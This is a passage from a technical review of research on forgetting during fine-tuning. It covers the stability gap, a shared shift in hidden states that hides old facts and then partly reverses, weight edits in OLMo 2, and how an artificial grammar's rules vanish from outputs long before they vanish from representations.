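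By this definition, the recovery experiment shows that most of the old facts survived, but not what was missing, because "alignment" covers anything that the retraining repaired. The model cannot simply have forgotten how to answer questions, since it correctly answered 99.9% of the questions about new people, which had the same form. Zucchet and colleagues saw a collapse even though their old and new data were both biographies written from the same templates. If the two collapses have the same cause, then a collapse doesn't require a change of task.

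The missing part must therefore be more specific than a question format. The model may answer questions about the two groups in slightly different ways, because it learned the old facts from biographies and the new ones from questions. Palit and colleagues, who include Zucchet, propose instead that all the old facts shift together and that this shift can reverse.

Zheng and colleagues looked for the lost alignment in the weights by comparing the directions in which different stages of training had changed them. An angle near 0° means that two stages changed the weights within the same space, and one near 90° means that the changes had almost nothing in common. The angle between the first 150 steps on the new questions and the training on the old questions was small. Later steps changed the weights in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers, which are closest to the input.

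The researchers conclude that the first 150 steps undo the old alignment. The angle alone cannot show this, because it is 0° for movement either back or further along the same line. Their map of the loss is better evidence of a conflict, because in the direction of the first 150 steps, the loss falls steeply on new questions but rises on old ones.

The researchers also measured how far the model's activations moved along their principal component, the direction in which they vary most. The activations moved during the early steps and again later, but these movements cancelled out over the full training on new questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the activations kept their earlier structure. But accuracy on old questions was still 11% at the end of training, so something else must have prevented the model from giving the old answers. A linear probe for the attributes of the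 people in the old questions would test more directly whether the activations still carried that information.

### Freezing the lower layers

To support their remedy, Zheng and colleagues analysed a simplified network of L linear layers, in which each layer adds its output to its input. If fine-tuning changes each layer's weights by at most ε, and the original weights have size at most δ, the final activations shift by at most

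L · ε · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · ‖X⁰‖

where ‖X⁰‖ is the size of the input. Fewer trainable layers mean a smaller possible shift. The formula would favour freezing the top layers just as much, and the researchers chose the bottom ones because the unusual weight changes occurred there.

The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training on the new people. "Stopped early" refers to a checkpoint at which accuracy on new questions had just passed 99%.

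| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay from 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay from 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

With four other methods that store no old data, the model answered at most 22.6% of old questions correctly while learning more than 99% of the new ones. One of these methods blocked weight changes in the direction the weights had moved during the first 150 steps, but it raised accuracy on old questions only to 13.3%. That direction varied from run to run, so blocking one version of it still let the weights move in others.

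Freezing was the best of the methods that used no old data, but its 44% is far below the 96% that retraining could recover. Most of the old facts that the model could no longer produce were therefore still in its weights. Freezing also makes new facts harder to learn. In the Llama 2 experiment, where the model had little to learn, freezing six layers kept compliance with harmful requests at 1.15%. In a test where Llama 3 had to learn ten sets of edited facts, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing a single layer after the first set raised the rate to 70.9%.

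### The stability gap

Replay gave Zheng and colleagues' model much better results by the end, but it did not prevent the early fall. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars had already described this pattern in image classifiers in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), where they named it the stability gap. Accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins, then recovers at least partly, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. Other researchers had overlooked the drop because they usually tested their networks only at the end of each task.

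De Lange and colleagues trained a network on 100 classes of images, divided into 20 tasks, and replayed stored images from earlier tasks. At the end, its average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%. But when they tested it after every training step, the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged only 0.5%. Testing every thousand steps missed the deepest drops and gave 3.6%. In another experiment, with rotated digits, the drops grew larger as the tasks became less alike.

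Better replay does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when training includes all of the old data. The slope of the loss may explain this. For the correct token, the slope is the token's probability minus one, so an old answer with a probability of 0.99 has a slope of only −0.01, while a new answer with a probability of 0.001 has a slope of −0.999. Even if half of a batch is old, the first step depends almost entirely on the new half, and the old examples have little effect until the model starts to get them wrong.

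*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the same drop and recovery in programs that learn by trial and error. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes an "extreme case" of this stability gap in language models trained further on a new language. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) still calls the gap "theoretically underexplained" for this kind of training.

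When a network recovers old facts while old examples are replayed in training, this is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than the test with invented people. The network may be learning the facts again, and researchers can only tell the difference by testing it on old facts that the replayed data leave out.

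## Old facts that return without being trained again

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new facts alone. Its recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly recovered. The fine-tuning data contained none of these old facts, so the model could not have relearned them from it. The researchers explain both the collapse and the recovery using a network small enough to analyse mathematically, then test the explanation in larger models.

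### Collapse, recovery and erosion

The experiment uses biographies of invented people, like those used by Zucchet and by Zheng and colleagues, but also divides the possible values of each attribute between two groups of people. Each of six attributes, such as birthplace or employer, has between 127 and 221 possible values, which the researchers split at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A have values only from the first half, and the 2,000 people in group B only from the second. If Boston is in the first half and Denver in the second, nobody in group A was born in Denver. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on both groups together until it had learned all the facts.

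The researchers then fine-tuned the model on data about 500 new people. In the main experiment, these people formed group B′, and their answers all came from B's half. In the control, the new people formed group C, and their answers came from both halves. The data were otherwise the same.

Fine-tuning on C made recall of both old groups decline slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ hardly affected B at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

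- **Collapse:** recall of A fell quickly, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
- **Recovery:** recall of A partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
- **Erosion:** recall of A declined again, this time slowly and without returning.

In the main transformer, which has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 12% after about 50 steps. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall fell only to 53%, at step 30, then recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on C, this second model recalled 94% of the old facts.

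The new biographies cannot explain the recovery because they contain no information about the people in A. Guessing cannot explain it either, since each half has at least 63 values and even a guess within the correct half would be right less than 2% of the time.

The ranking of the answers shows that the model had kept information about most of A's facts. At its lowest point, the first transformer recalled only 12% of these facts, but for 86% of all A's facts it still ranked the correct answer above every other value in A's half. For someone born in Boston, it would typically still score Boston above every other city in A's half, but it now scored a city from B's half even higher.

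### A memory with two layers

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model that stores facts as pairs of keys and answers, as in the theory of Kaplan and colleagues. Here each key has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

The vector μ is the same for every fact, and eᵢ is a random vector for fact i, both of length 1. The number α sets how much the keys have in common. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. Real prompts share structure in a similar way, as in "The hometown of … is", where only the name changes.

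The network turns a key into probabilities for the answers in three steps:

h = W₁k

x = √d · h / ‖h‖

p = softmax(W₂x)

The first matrix, W₁, produces a hidden state h. Normalisation then rescales h to a fixed length, √d, where d is the number of entries in h. The second matrix, W₂, called the readout, computes a logit for each answer. Current transformers also have normalisation layers, and in the ones studied here the last one comes just before the readout.

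In the simulations, the network had 32 possible answers, 16 in each half, and A, B and B′ each contained 128 facts. With α at 0.5, recall of A fell to 17% during fine-tuning on B′ and had recovered to 55% after about 1,000 steps.

### Why the old facts move together

Training on a new fact changes W₁, which moves the hidden states of other facts too. The hidden state of an old fact a changes at the rate

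dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · kₐ) δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄

Here n is the number of new facts, δ_b is the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state of new fact b, and δ̄ is the average of these slopes. Because every pair of keys overlaps by about α, the result hardly depends on the choice of old fact a. The hidden states of all old facts therefore move in nearly the same direction at nearly the same speed, which Palit and colleagues call the common shift.

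The shift's effect on the predictions depends on which answers the new facts use. Suppose that, averaged over the new facts, the network at first gives each of the 32 answers a probability of 1/32. In B′, each answer from B's half is correct for about 1/16 of the facts, and no answer from A's half is correct. The average slope of the loss for a logit is the answer's average probability minus the fraction of facts for which it is correct. This slope is +1/32 for each answer in A's half and −1/32 for each answer in B's half, so training lowers the 16 logits for A's half and raises the 16 for B's half. In C, each answer is correct for about 1/32 of the facts, so the average slope is close to zero.

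This common push acts much faster than the network learns individual facts. The error on one new fact affects its own hidden state with a weight of 1/n, or 1/128 in the simulation. The part common to all errors affects every hidden state with a weight of α, or 0.5, which is 64 times as large. So the network learns which half contains the new answers well before it learns which answer belongs to whom.

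An example shows why the shift hides facts from A but not those from B. Suppose that, for a fact from A, the correct answer has a logit of 6, the next best answer in A's half has 2 and the best answer in B's half has 1. If the shift lowers all logits in A's half by 3 and raises those in B's half by 3, the three logits become 3, −1 and 4. The correct answer still leads the next best answer in A's half by 4, but the network now gives the answer from B's half. For a fact from B, the same shift only increases the correct answer's lead over answers from A's half.

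The simulations fit this description. At the lowest point, 82% of the predictions for A were answers from B's half, but 93% of A's facts still had their correct answer ranked first within A's own half. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states of the old facts had also risen from 0.06 to 0.54. Normalisation contributes to this because it fixes the length of each hidden state, so when the part shared between facts grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks.

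### Why normalisation reverses the shift

The limited room in the hidden state also causes the recovery. Before fine-tuning, the network gives confident wrong answers about new people, much as Zucchet and colleagues found in their larger model. The individual parts of the new hidden states point to these wrong answers, so a larger common shift lowers the loss by shrinking those parts. Later, the individual parts point to the correct answers, and shrinking them makes predictions of the new facts worse. Training then reduces the shift. The old hidden states move back too, because their keys share the component μ with the new keys.

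If all new facts have the same shift and individual parts of the same length, the size of the shift, s, changes at the rate

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here σ is the length of the individual part of a new hidden state. The shared margin, γ_sh, measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions. The individual margin, γ_ind, measures the same for the individual parts. All other factors are positive, so the sign of σγ_sh − sγ_ind determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

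Take σ = 1 and compare two moments, with invented values:

| Moment | s | γ_sh | γ_ind | σγ_sh − sγ_ind | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, new facts confidently wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.7 | grows |
| Later, new facts mostly learned | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.98 | shrinks |

At the start s is zero, so only the shared margin matters, and it pushes the hidden states towards the half with the new answers. This margin soon becomes small, because the shared direction can choose between the halves but not between answers within a half. From then on, the individual margin controls the shift, which peaks at about the time this margin turns positive.

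With the later values in the table, the shift would settle at s = σγ_sh/γ_ind = 0.04. In practice it stops earlier, because as the errors on the new facts go away, both margins shrink towards zero and the pull disappears.

A more detailed version of the equation, which allows the new facts to differ, matched the simulated shift to within 1% of its range. Its margins were taken from the simulation at each step, so this test confirms how the margins drive the shift, but the equation does not predict when the margins change.

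Reversing the shift helps only if the old facts are still there to read out. The readout weights for A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse, because the network soon stopped giving these answers any probability for the new people, which left no errors to correct. By the end of fine-tuning, these weights had changed by 10%, compared with more than 60% for the answers in B's half.

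### What happens without each ingredient

When the keys share less structure, the collapse is slower, and at α = 0 only gradual forgetting remains. The same is true when the new answers come from both halves. The old hidden states then still move together nearly as far as before, but the push towards B's half is ten times smaller. Without normalisation, recall of A collapses and never returns. The equation for the shift becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that could pull the shift back. Replacing normalisation with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, has the same effect on recall.

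Palit and colleagues also removed the shift directly at each checkpoint by taking out the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared component μ and keeping the rest of the network as trained. When recall of A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, so by then some of the loss had another cause.

That cause is a separate change in each old hidden state. The individual parts of two keys overlap slightly, so each new fact also moves every old state by a small amount, which differs between old facts. Normalisation does not reverse these movements, which accumulate as long as the network makes errors on new facts. When the network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. Kaplan and colleagues' Milan example shows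 the same kind of swap.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent this slower loss. Blocking changes along the shared direction throughout training avoided the collapse, and the network still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of A's facts, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Replay had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers replayed 16 of A's 128 facts and tested only the other 112, so the model could not have relearned the tested facts from replay. At the lowest point, recall of these facts was 50% with replay and 17% without it, but at the end it was 62% with replay and 54% without it. The replayed facts counteract the shift that they share with the rest, but they contain no information about the changes specific to each of the other facts. This resembles Hinton and Plaut's result with random associations.

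The readout also stores part of the bias towards B's half, and nothing reverses that part. When the researchers froze the readout during fine-tuning, recall recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Other papers describe slow forgetting differently. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change in their models' representations to accumulated noise in the weight updates, which a later section discusses. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, use "erosion" for many weak conflicts that all push in the same direction. That is closer to Palit and colleagues' common shift than to Palit and colleagues' use of the word "erosion".

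### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

The transformer behaved much like the minimal model. The average hidden state of A's facts moved quickly away from its starting point and then partly returned. The changes specific to each fact grew more slowly but eventually became larger.

To test whether the common shift caused the collapse, the researchers took the change in logits since the start of fine-tuning, averaged it over all the people in A for each attribute, and subtracted that average from each person's logits. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. The correction is the same for every person, so it cannot supply the information that one person was born in Boston and another in Chicago, and the network must have kept that information.

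The researchers also did the opposite, keeping only the average change. Accuracy still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower than in the trained model, so the average change alone doesn't account for every wrong answer. For many old facts, it leaves the model only slightly favouring the correct answer over answers from B's half, and the individual changes then make it favour the wrong one. Without the average change, the individual changes were too small to cause a collapse.

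In Palit and colleagues' transformer with both attention and feed-forward layers, the feed-forward weights accounted for about half of the shift. The attention weights that determine what information moves between tokens accounted for about another half, and those that determine where the model attends accounted for 3%. Attention patterns could therefore stay stable even when the attention layers change considerably. This matters for Zucchet and colleagues' conclusion that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers, which they based partly on stable attention patterns.

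### When recovery begins

If the shift reverses because the model has learned the new facts, recovery should depend on progress with those facts rather than the number of training steps. The researchers varied the learning rate and batch size in the attention-only transformer. The lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point.

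The lowest point can come at different levels of accuracy on the new facts, though. With 125 new people instead of 500, it came when the model already recalled 89% of the new facts. In the minimal model, the shift peaked when the individual margin turned positive, however many new facts there were, so accuracy on the new facts is only a rough substitute for that margin.

Fewer new people also made the collapse shallower, as in the earlier biography studies. With 125 or 250 new people, the transformer with feed-forward layers always recalled more than 90% of A's facts. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. The equation does not predict this because it treats training as continuous, with the learning rate affecting only how fast training goes.

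### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then studied OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The old facts were 422 real ones from a standard collection, such as who makes a product or where a company has its headquarters. The model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. The researchers made sure no new answer began with the same token as an old one.

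The researchers fine-tuned the model in separate runs on two kinds of new facts. One set covered 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other contained 1,415 facts that the model did not already know, each naming the manufacturer of a real product.

Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% in both runs, then fell. It rose because fine-tuning on documents full of facts made the model more likely to give an answer at all, not because the model gained new knowledge. For 47 of the 54 facts it initially got wrong, the correct answer was already more probable than the other possible answers, but some other continuation of the sentence was even more probable.

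The old facts appear in many different sentences, so the researchers could not subtract a single average from the logits and edited the weights instead. The singular value decomposition splits any change to a weight matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and the largest is the top singular direction. In the minimal model, the part of the change common to all the new facts is a single rank-one piece. This piece dominates the change early in fine-tuning, so the top singular direction should contain most of the shift.

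The researchers removed this piece from the change in each of 112 weight matrices and tested the edited model. On average, the piece made up about 15% of the squared size of the change. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size. Results for the invented people are lowest at step 80. All figures in the table are percentages.

| New facts and step | Old facts, ordinary fine-tuning | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, top direction removed |
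|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, step 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, step 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

The edit brought back most of the lost facts, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. A random direction hardly overlaps with the changes made in fine-tuning, so subtracting it undoes almost none of them. The control shows that an arbitrary edit of this size does not help, but undoing a different 15% of the change might have helped just as much.

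The edit also removed some of what the model had learned about the new facts, so it might merely have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared each edited model with the unedited model at the point where it recalled the same share of new facts. When both models recalled 66% of the new facts about real products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited one 72%. Stopping training at that point would therefore have produced most of the edit's improvement at step 400, where recall of old facts rose from 55% to 79%. At an earlier stage, when both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the edit had a larger advantage, with 88% of the old facts recalled against 73%.

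### Invented people and real products

Without any edit, recall of the old facts recovered only in the run with invented people. With real products, it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers' explanation is that an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, whereas a product often hints at its manufacturer, as a car model does at its carmaker.

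In the first case, the shared direction only helps the model find the region of the new answers. In the second, it also helps the model choose within that region, so training does not remove the shift. In the equation, this means the shared margin never becomes small. If it stayed at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.02 in the example above, the shift would settle at 0.8 instead of 0.04. These numbers only illustrate the idea, since the keys in the minimal model contain no hints about their answers.

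Palit and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off. A pattern that connects the new facts helps a model generalise to them and learn them faster. In the table, 46% of the product facts were learned by step 80, compared with only 3% of the facts about invented people. But the same pattern may prevent the model from recovering the old facts.

Recall of the old facts fell much further in the run with invented people than in the run with products, and at step 400, after some recovery, it was still lower, at 38% compared with 55%. With 1,000 invented people instead of 250, the drop was deeper and lasted longer.

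The two datasets differ in more than how much their subjects reveal. One has four kinds of fact and the other has one. The invented people have 66 possible answers, while the products have 407 manufacturers, and only the products are real. A better test would use the same invented names and answers in both runs and make the names informative in only one. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model. They also call their minimal model "deliberately extreme" and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, though they think the collapse may be more general.

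### How much forgetting the shift explains

Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one form of the lost "task alignment" that Zheng and colleagues proposed. But in the earlier biography studies, the answers for the new people seem to have come from the same lists as those for the old ones, much as in fine-tuning on C, which caused no collapse here. The earlier studies used far more people, and their new questions or learning rates may have produced a different kind of shift, so the two collapses may have different causes.

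Other researchers have also seen lost abilities return without retraining on the old data. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), language models trained on the same documents in a repeating order began to recover each forgotten document before they were trained on it again. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image-and-text models on five skills in turn, including counting objects. Learning to count lowered the models' scores on eight unrelated benchmarks, but the scores partly recovered when the models learned the next skill.

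Their explanation also involves a shift towards the new answers. As a model learned to count, it gave number words a higher probability in ordinary image captions, and this rise closely tracked the drop in performance on the other benchmarks. For example, one model described a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". The recovery is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the return of A's facts, because training on the next skill may have retaught the model to answer other kinds of question.

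A bias towards certain words explains little of the forgetting in some other models. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models on ordinary web text, most of them an original and a version with further training. Yang fitted a fixed bonus or penalty for each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens in each model, which recovered less than 10% of the lost performance in every pair. For OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, it recovered 6%, or 23% when Yang also adjusted the temperature.

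These results do not contradict the experiments with facts. Yang applied the same correction in every context, whereas Palit and colleagues used a separate average for each attribute, or edited weights whose effect depends on the context. Yang's correction would mostly miss a shift towards company names after "works for" and towards cities after "was born in". Predicting web text also requires many abilities besides recalling facts, and further training may damage some of them in ways that no common shift describes.

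## Grammar rules and a second language: outputs change long before representations

In Palit and colleagues' models, a common shift hid old facts early in fine-tuning and then partly reversed. Other changes keep accumulating and can eventually destroy what the model still stores. Luo and colleagues measured how long this takes by fine-tuning small transformers for up to ten million steps. The old behaviour soon disappeared from the outputs, but the representations behind it stayed intact for orders of magnitude longer. A second model, trained on English and French, went through the same changes in the same order, but much faster.

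### A grammar small enough to write out

The training data come from an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced it in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) to study how much data a deep network needs to learn a layered structure. A program starts with one symbol and replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. It then replaces each of those in the same way, and so on down to the tokens. Every symbol has several possible replacements, called synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol.

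Here is a tiny grammar of this kind, invented for illustration, with two levels and two rules per symbol:

| Level | Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | x y | z x |
| 2 | Q | y x | x x |
| 2 | R | z z | y y |
| 1 | x | a b | c a |
| 1 | y | a c | b c |
| 1 | z | b b | c c |

The program might replace P with "x y", then x with "a b" and y with "a c", which gives the sequence "abac". The network's input contains only the tokens a, b and c. No pair appears twice at the same level, so each sequence has only one possible reading. In "caac", for example, "ca" can only come from x and "ac" can only come from y, so the sequence comes from P.

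With both rules available, the grammar produces 24 sequences, and pretraining uses all of them. For fine-tuning, the program drops the rules in the last column, which leaves only "abac", "acab" and "bbbb". These three were already in the pretraining data, so the network has no new rules to learn.

The main experiment uses four levels, 24 symbols per level and six rules per symbol. A sequence has 16 tokens and requires 15 rule choices, so there are 24 · 6¹⁵ possible sequences, or about 11 trillion. Luo and colleagues kept three of the six rules for every symbol, which leaves about 344 million sequences, or one in 32,768 of the original set. They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar for a million steps, then continued training it on the reduced grammar.

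In pretraining, the network learned the rules from the bottom up. Above the lowest level, each level took about six times as much data as the one below it. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in diffusion models, a different type of generator. With an intermediate amount of data, those models produced sequences that were coherent in their small parts but not as a whole.

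### Measuring outputs and representations separately

Luo and colleagues sampled 8,192 sequences from each checkpoint at temperature 1 and counted the deleted rules in them. In the small grammar, for example, the output "caac" uses the deleted rule for x but kept rules for P and y, so half of its level 1 rules and none of its level 2 rules are deleted ones.

Of the three sets of test sequences, "abac" would belong to the kept grammar set, "ccca" to the deleted grammar set, and "caac" to the set for deleted grammar in context, because only its last token and the symbols above that token follow kept rules. After "caa", the kept rules allow only c, but the network can infer this only if it parses "ca" as x. If it parsed "ca" as y, it would predict b.

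The representation probe measures how much the activations for synonymous contexts overlap. It would compare "aba" with "caa", since both call for c. The reference value would come from comparing "aba" with "aca", which begins with y instead of x and calls for b.

The researchers also trained linear probes to identify symbols from the activations. They fitted each probe only on sequences with kept rules and tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule had replaced a kept one. For example, they tested whether a probe trained to recognise x from "ab" could also recognise it from "ca".

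### From neighbouring tokens to whole sequences

At the start of fine-tuning, half of the rules in the network's outputs were absent from the new data. This share fell to nearly zero at every level, first for pairs of neighbouring tokens and last for the rule that joins the two halves of the sequence. The order was the same in all four runs, each with its own randomly drawn grammar.

During the transition, individual outputs mixed old and new behaviour. Even before fine-tuning, nearly every output combined rules that would later be deleted with rules that would stay, because each sequence involves 15 separate choices. If the share of deleted rules has dropped to 5% at every level and the choices are independent, 54% of outputs still use at least one deleted rule. Since the lower levels change first, an output can follow the new data in its small details while its overall structure still follows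 an old rule. Some early outputs also broke the grammar altogether, but such errors later became rare.

The representations changed much later than the outputs. The overlap between synonyms stayed close to 1 after the deleted rules had disappeared from the outputs, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. It then fell at about the same time for symbols at all three levels that Luo and colleagues tested, whereas the outputs had changed one level at a time.

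The test losses followed the same two stages. Loss on the deleted grammar rose as soon as the outputs changed and kept rising. Loss on the deleted grammar in context fell at first, along with loss on the kept grammar, and stayed near the lowest possible value for a long time. It rose only when the overlap between synonyms fell. The probe is therefore unlikely to have detected only a harmless change in how the network encodes the symbols.

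Representations lasted longer in networks trained on grammars with eight or ten rules per symbol than in those trained on grammars with six. However, the networks trained on the larger grammars had ten times as much pretraining and ended it with larger weights, so the number of rules may not be the reason.

### Why the larger patterns disappear later

If k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level, the time t_ℓ that a deleted rule takes to disappear from the outputs is roughly

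t_ℓ ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

With three rules kept, the times for the rules at levels 1 to 4 to disappear are in the ratio 1.7 : 3 : 5.2 : 9, so the highest rule takes about five times as long as the lowest. Keeping more rules slows the process. With five rules kept, the four values are 2.2, 5, 11.2 and 25.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to how much the deletion changes the probabilities of the next token. At the lowest level, a token has on average six possible partners, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, three remain, each with probability 1/3. The deletion therefore raises three probabilities by 1/6 and lowers three by 1/6. Across all 24 tokens, the root-mean-square change is 1/12, or 0.083.

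At higher levels, the context determines only a symbol further up the tree, and many chains of rules lead from that symbol to the next token. Averaging over these chains makes the probabilities of the different tokens more equal, both before and after the deletion, so the deletion changes them less. For v symbols and m original rules, the typical change is

δ_ℓ ≈ √(1 − (k/m)^ℓ) / (√v · k^(ℓ/2))

If the time needed is inversely proportional to this change, the formula gives the simple law whenever k is much smaller than m. In the main experiment, k is half of m, and the two predictions differ somewhat:

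| Level | Typical change in probability | Time relative to level 1, full formula | Time relative to level 1, simple law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

The measured curves line up when the researchers rescale time by the simple law. This also works in a smaller grammar where they kept two, four or six of eight rules. The law's derivation assumes that the number of rules kept is much smaller than the total, but the law still describes the results when six of the eight are kept.

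The derivation treats the network as a fixed set of features with one trainable layer on top, and assumes that the first training step sets the pace for the rest. To check this, Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the transformer, in which the way each weight affects the logits cannot change. It began to lose the deleted rules at the lowest level at the same time as the real network, but was slower at every higher level. The real network must therefore change its features to suppress the higher rules so quickly, even though it continues to represent synonyms alike. The researchers say it is an open problem why the law still works at these levels.

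The explanation has another gap, because the experiments use Adam, a training algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. A weak signal should therefore not be learned slowly merely because it is weak. It may be learned slowly because it shares weights with stronger signals from lower levels, but the simplified model does not include this effect.

### A steady push and a random walk

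Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change in representations to noise. Each training step uses a random batch of 128 sequences, so its gradient differs from the average over all data. Once the outputs fit the new data, the average gradient is small, but the random differences remain. They propose that this noise gradually degrades the network's representation of the deleted rules, which the average gradient neither protects nor damages.

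With Adam, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. In t steps, it travels ηt if it always moves in the same direction, but typically only η√t if the direction is random, because the steps partly cancel. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight needs 100 steps to move by 0.01 in a constant direction, but about 10,000 to drift that far at random. Tripling the learning rate divides the first number of steps by 3 and the second by 9, to about 33 and 1,100.

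The results matched this prediction at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The time for deleted rules to disappear from the outputs was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time for representations to decay was inversely proportional to its square. The same was true of the linear probes. Later in fine-tuning, the weights' distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly in proportion to √t, as in a random walk.

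A lower learning rate therefore widens the gap between the two stages. If a developer makes the learning rate ten times smaller and trains for ten times as many steps, a constant push moves the weights as far as before, but random drift moves them only about a third as far. This may help explain why Jain and colleagues found old abilities largely intact after fine-tuning at a low learning rate but had weaker evidence of this at a higher one.

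*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) had already shown mathematically that gradient noise can change a network's internal representations while its performance stays the same. In that much simpler network, an input's representation drifts more slowly when the input appears more often. The deleted rules never appear in fine-tuning, so nothing in the new data keeps their representations from drifting.

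Fine-tuning might instead keep pushing down the probability of the deleted rules until it damages their representations. Luo and colleagues tested this by removing a wrong token from the loss whenever its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes it less than 1/2,900 as probable as the top token. The share of deleted rules in the outputs then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, so continued suppression is not the cause. The kept rules could still exert a weak but steady push under this loss, and the main evidence against that is how the decay depends on the learning rate.

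Two other changes to the training made the decay slower or faster. The first pulls every weight a little towards its pretrained value θ₀ at each step, and the second, ordinary weight decay, pulls it towards zero:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

λ sets the strength of the pull. Acting alone, either pull brings the weights close to its target in about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1. The deleted rules disappeared from the outputs in far fewer steps, so neither pull changed how quickly this happened. But a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights kept the linear probes nearly perfect for the whole run, while strong weight decay made them fail sooner. A network can therefore keep its representation of a rule indefinitely after it stops using the rule in its outputs.

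### What relearning time measures

Researchers who study unlearning often use relearning to test whether a model has really lost some knowledge. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) reports that a network's errors suggested two methods had removed a set of images from its memory. However, the network relearned the images very quickly, so most of the information was still there. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) describes relearning time as a proxy for the information left in the weights.

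Luo and colleagues applied this test to checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning. They retrained each one on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the rules at a given level, close to the original 50%. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch. They used only one grammar and one starting network, so the details could differ in other runs.

After the outputs had changed but before the representations decayed, the fine-tuned network relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than a new network learned them, and the advantage was greatest at level 4. By the last checkpoint, the representations had decayed, and the fine-tuned network was faster only at level 4 and slower at levels 2 and 3. It was always slower at level 1, because a new network learns that level in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression.

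Relearning time also rose while the linear probes were still nearly perfect, so relearning time does not depend only on what the network has stored. Fine-tuning keeps lowering the logits of tokens that follow the deleted rules after those rules disappear from the outputs, and retraining has to raise them again. Suppose an old token's logit is 5 below that of its only alternative at one checkpoint and 15 below at a later one. The token's probability is about 0.7% at the first and 0.00003% at the second, so it would be rare or absent in a small sample from either. If retraining closes the gap at a constant rate, it takes three times as long from the second checkpoint, even if the layers that detect the old rule have not changed.

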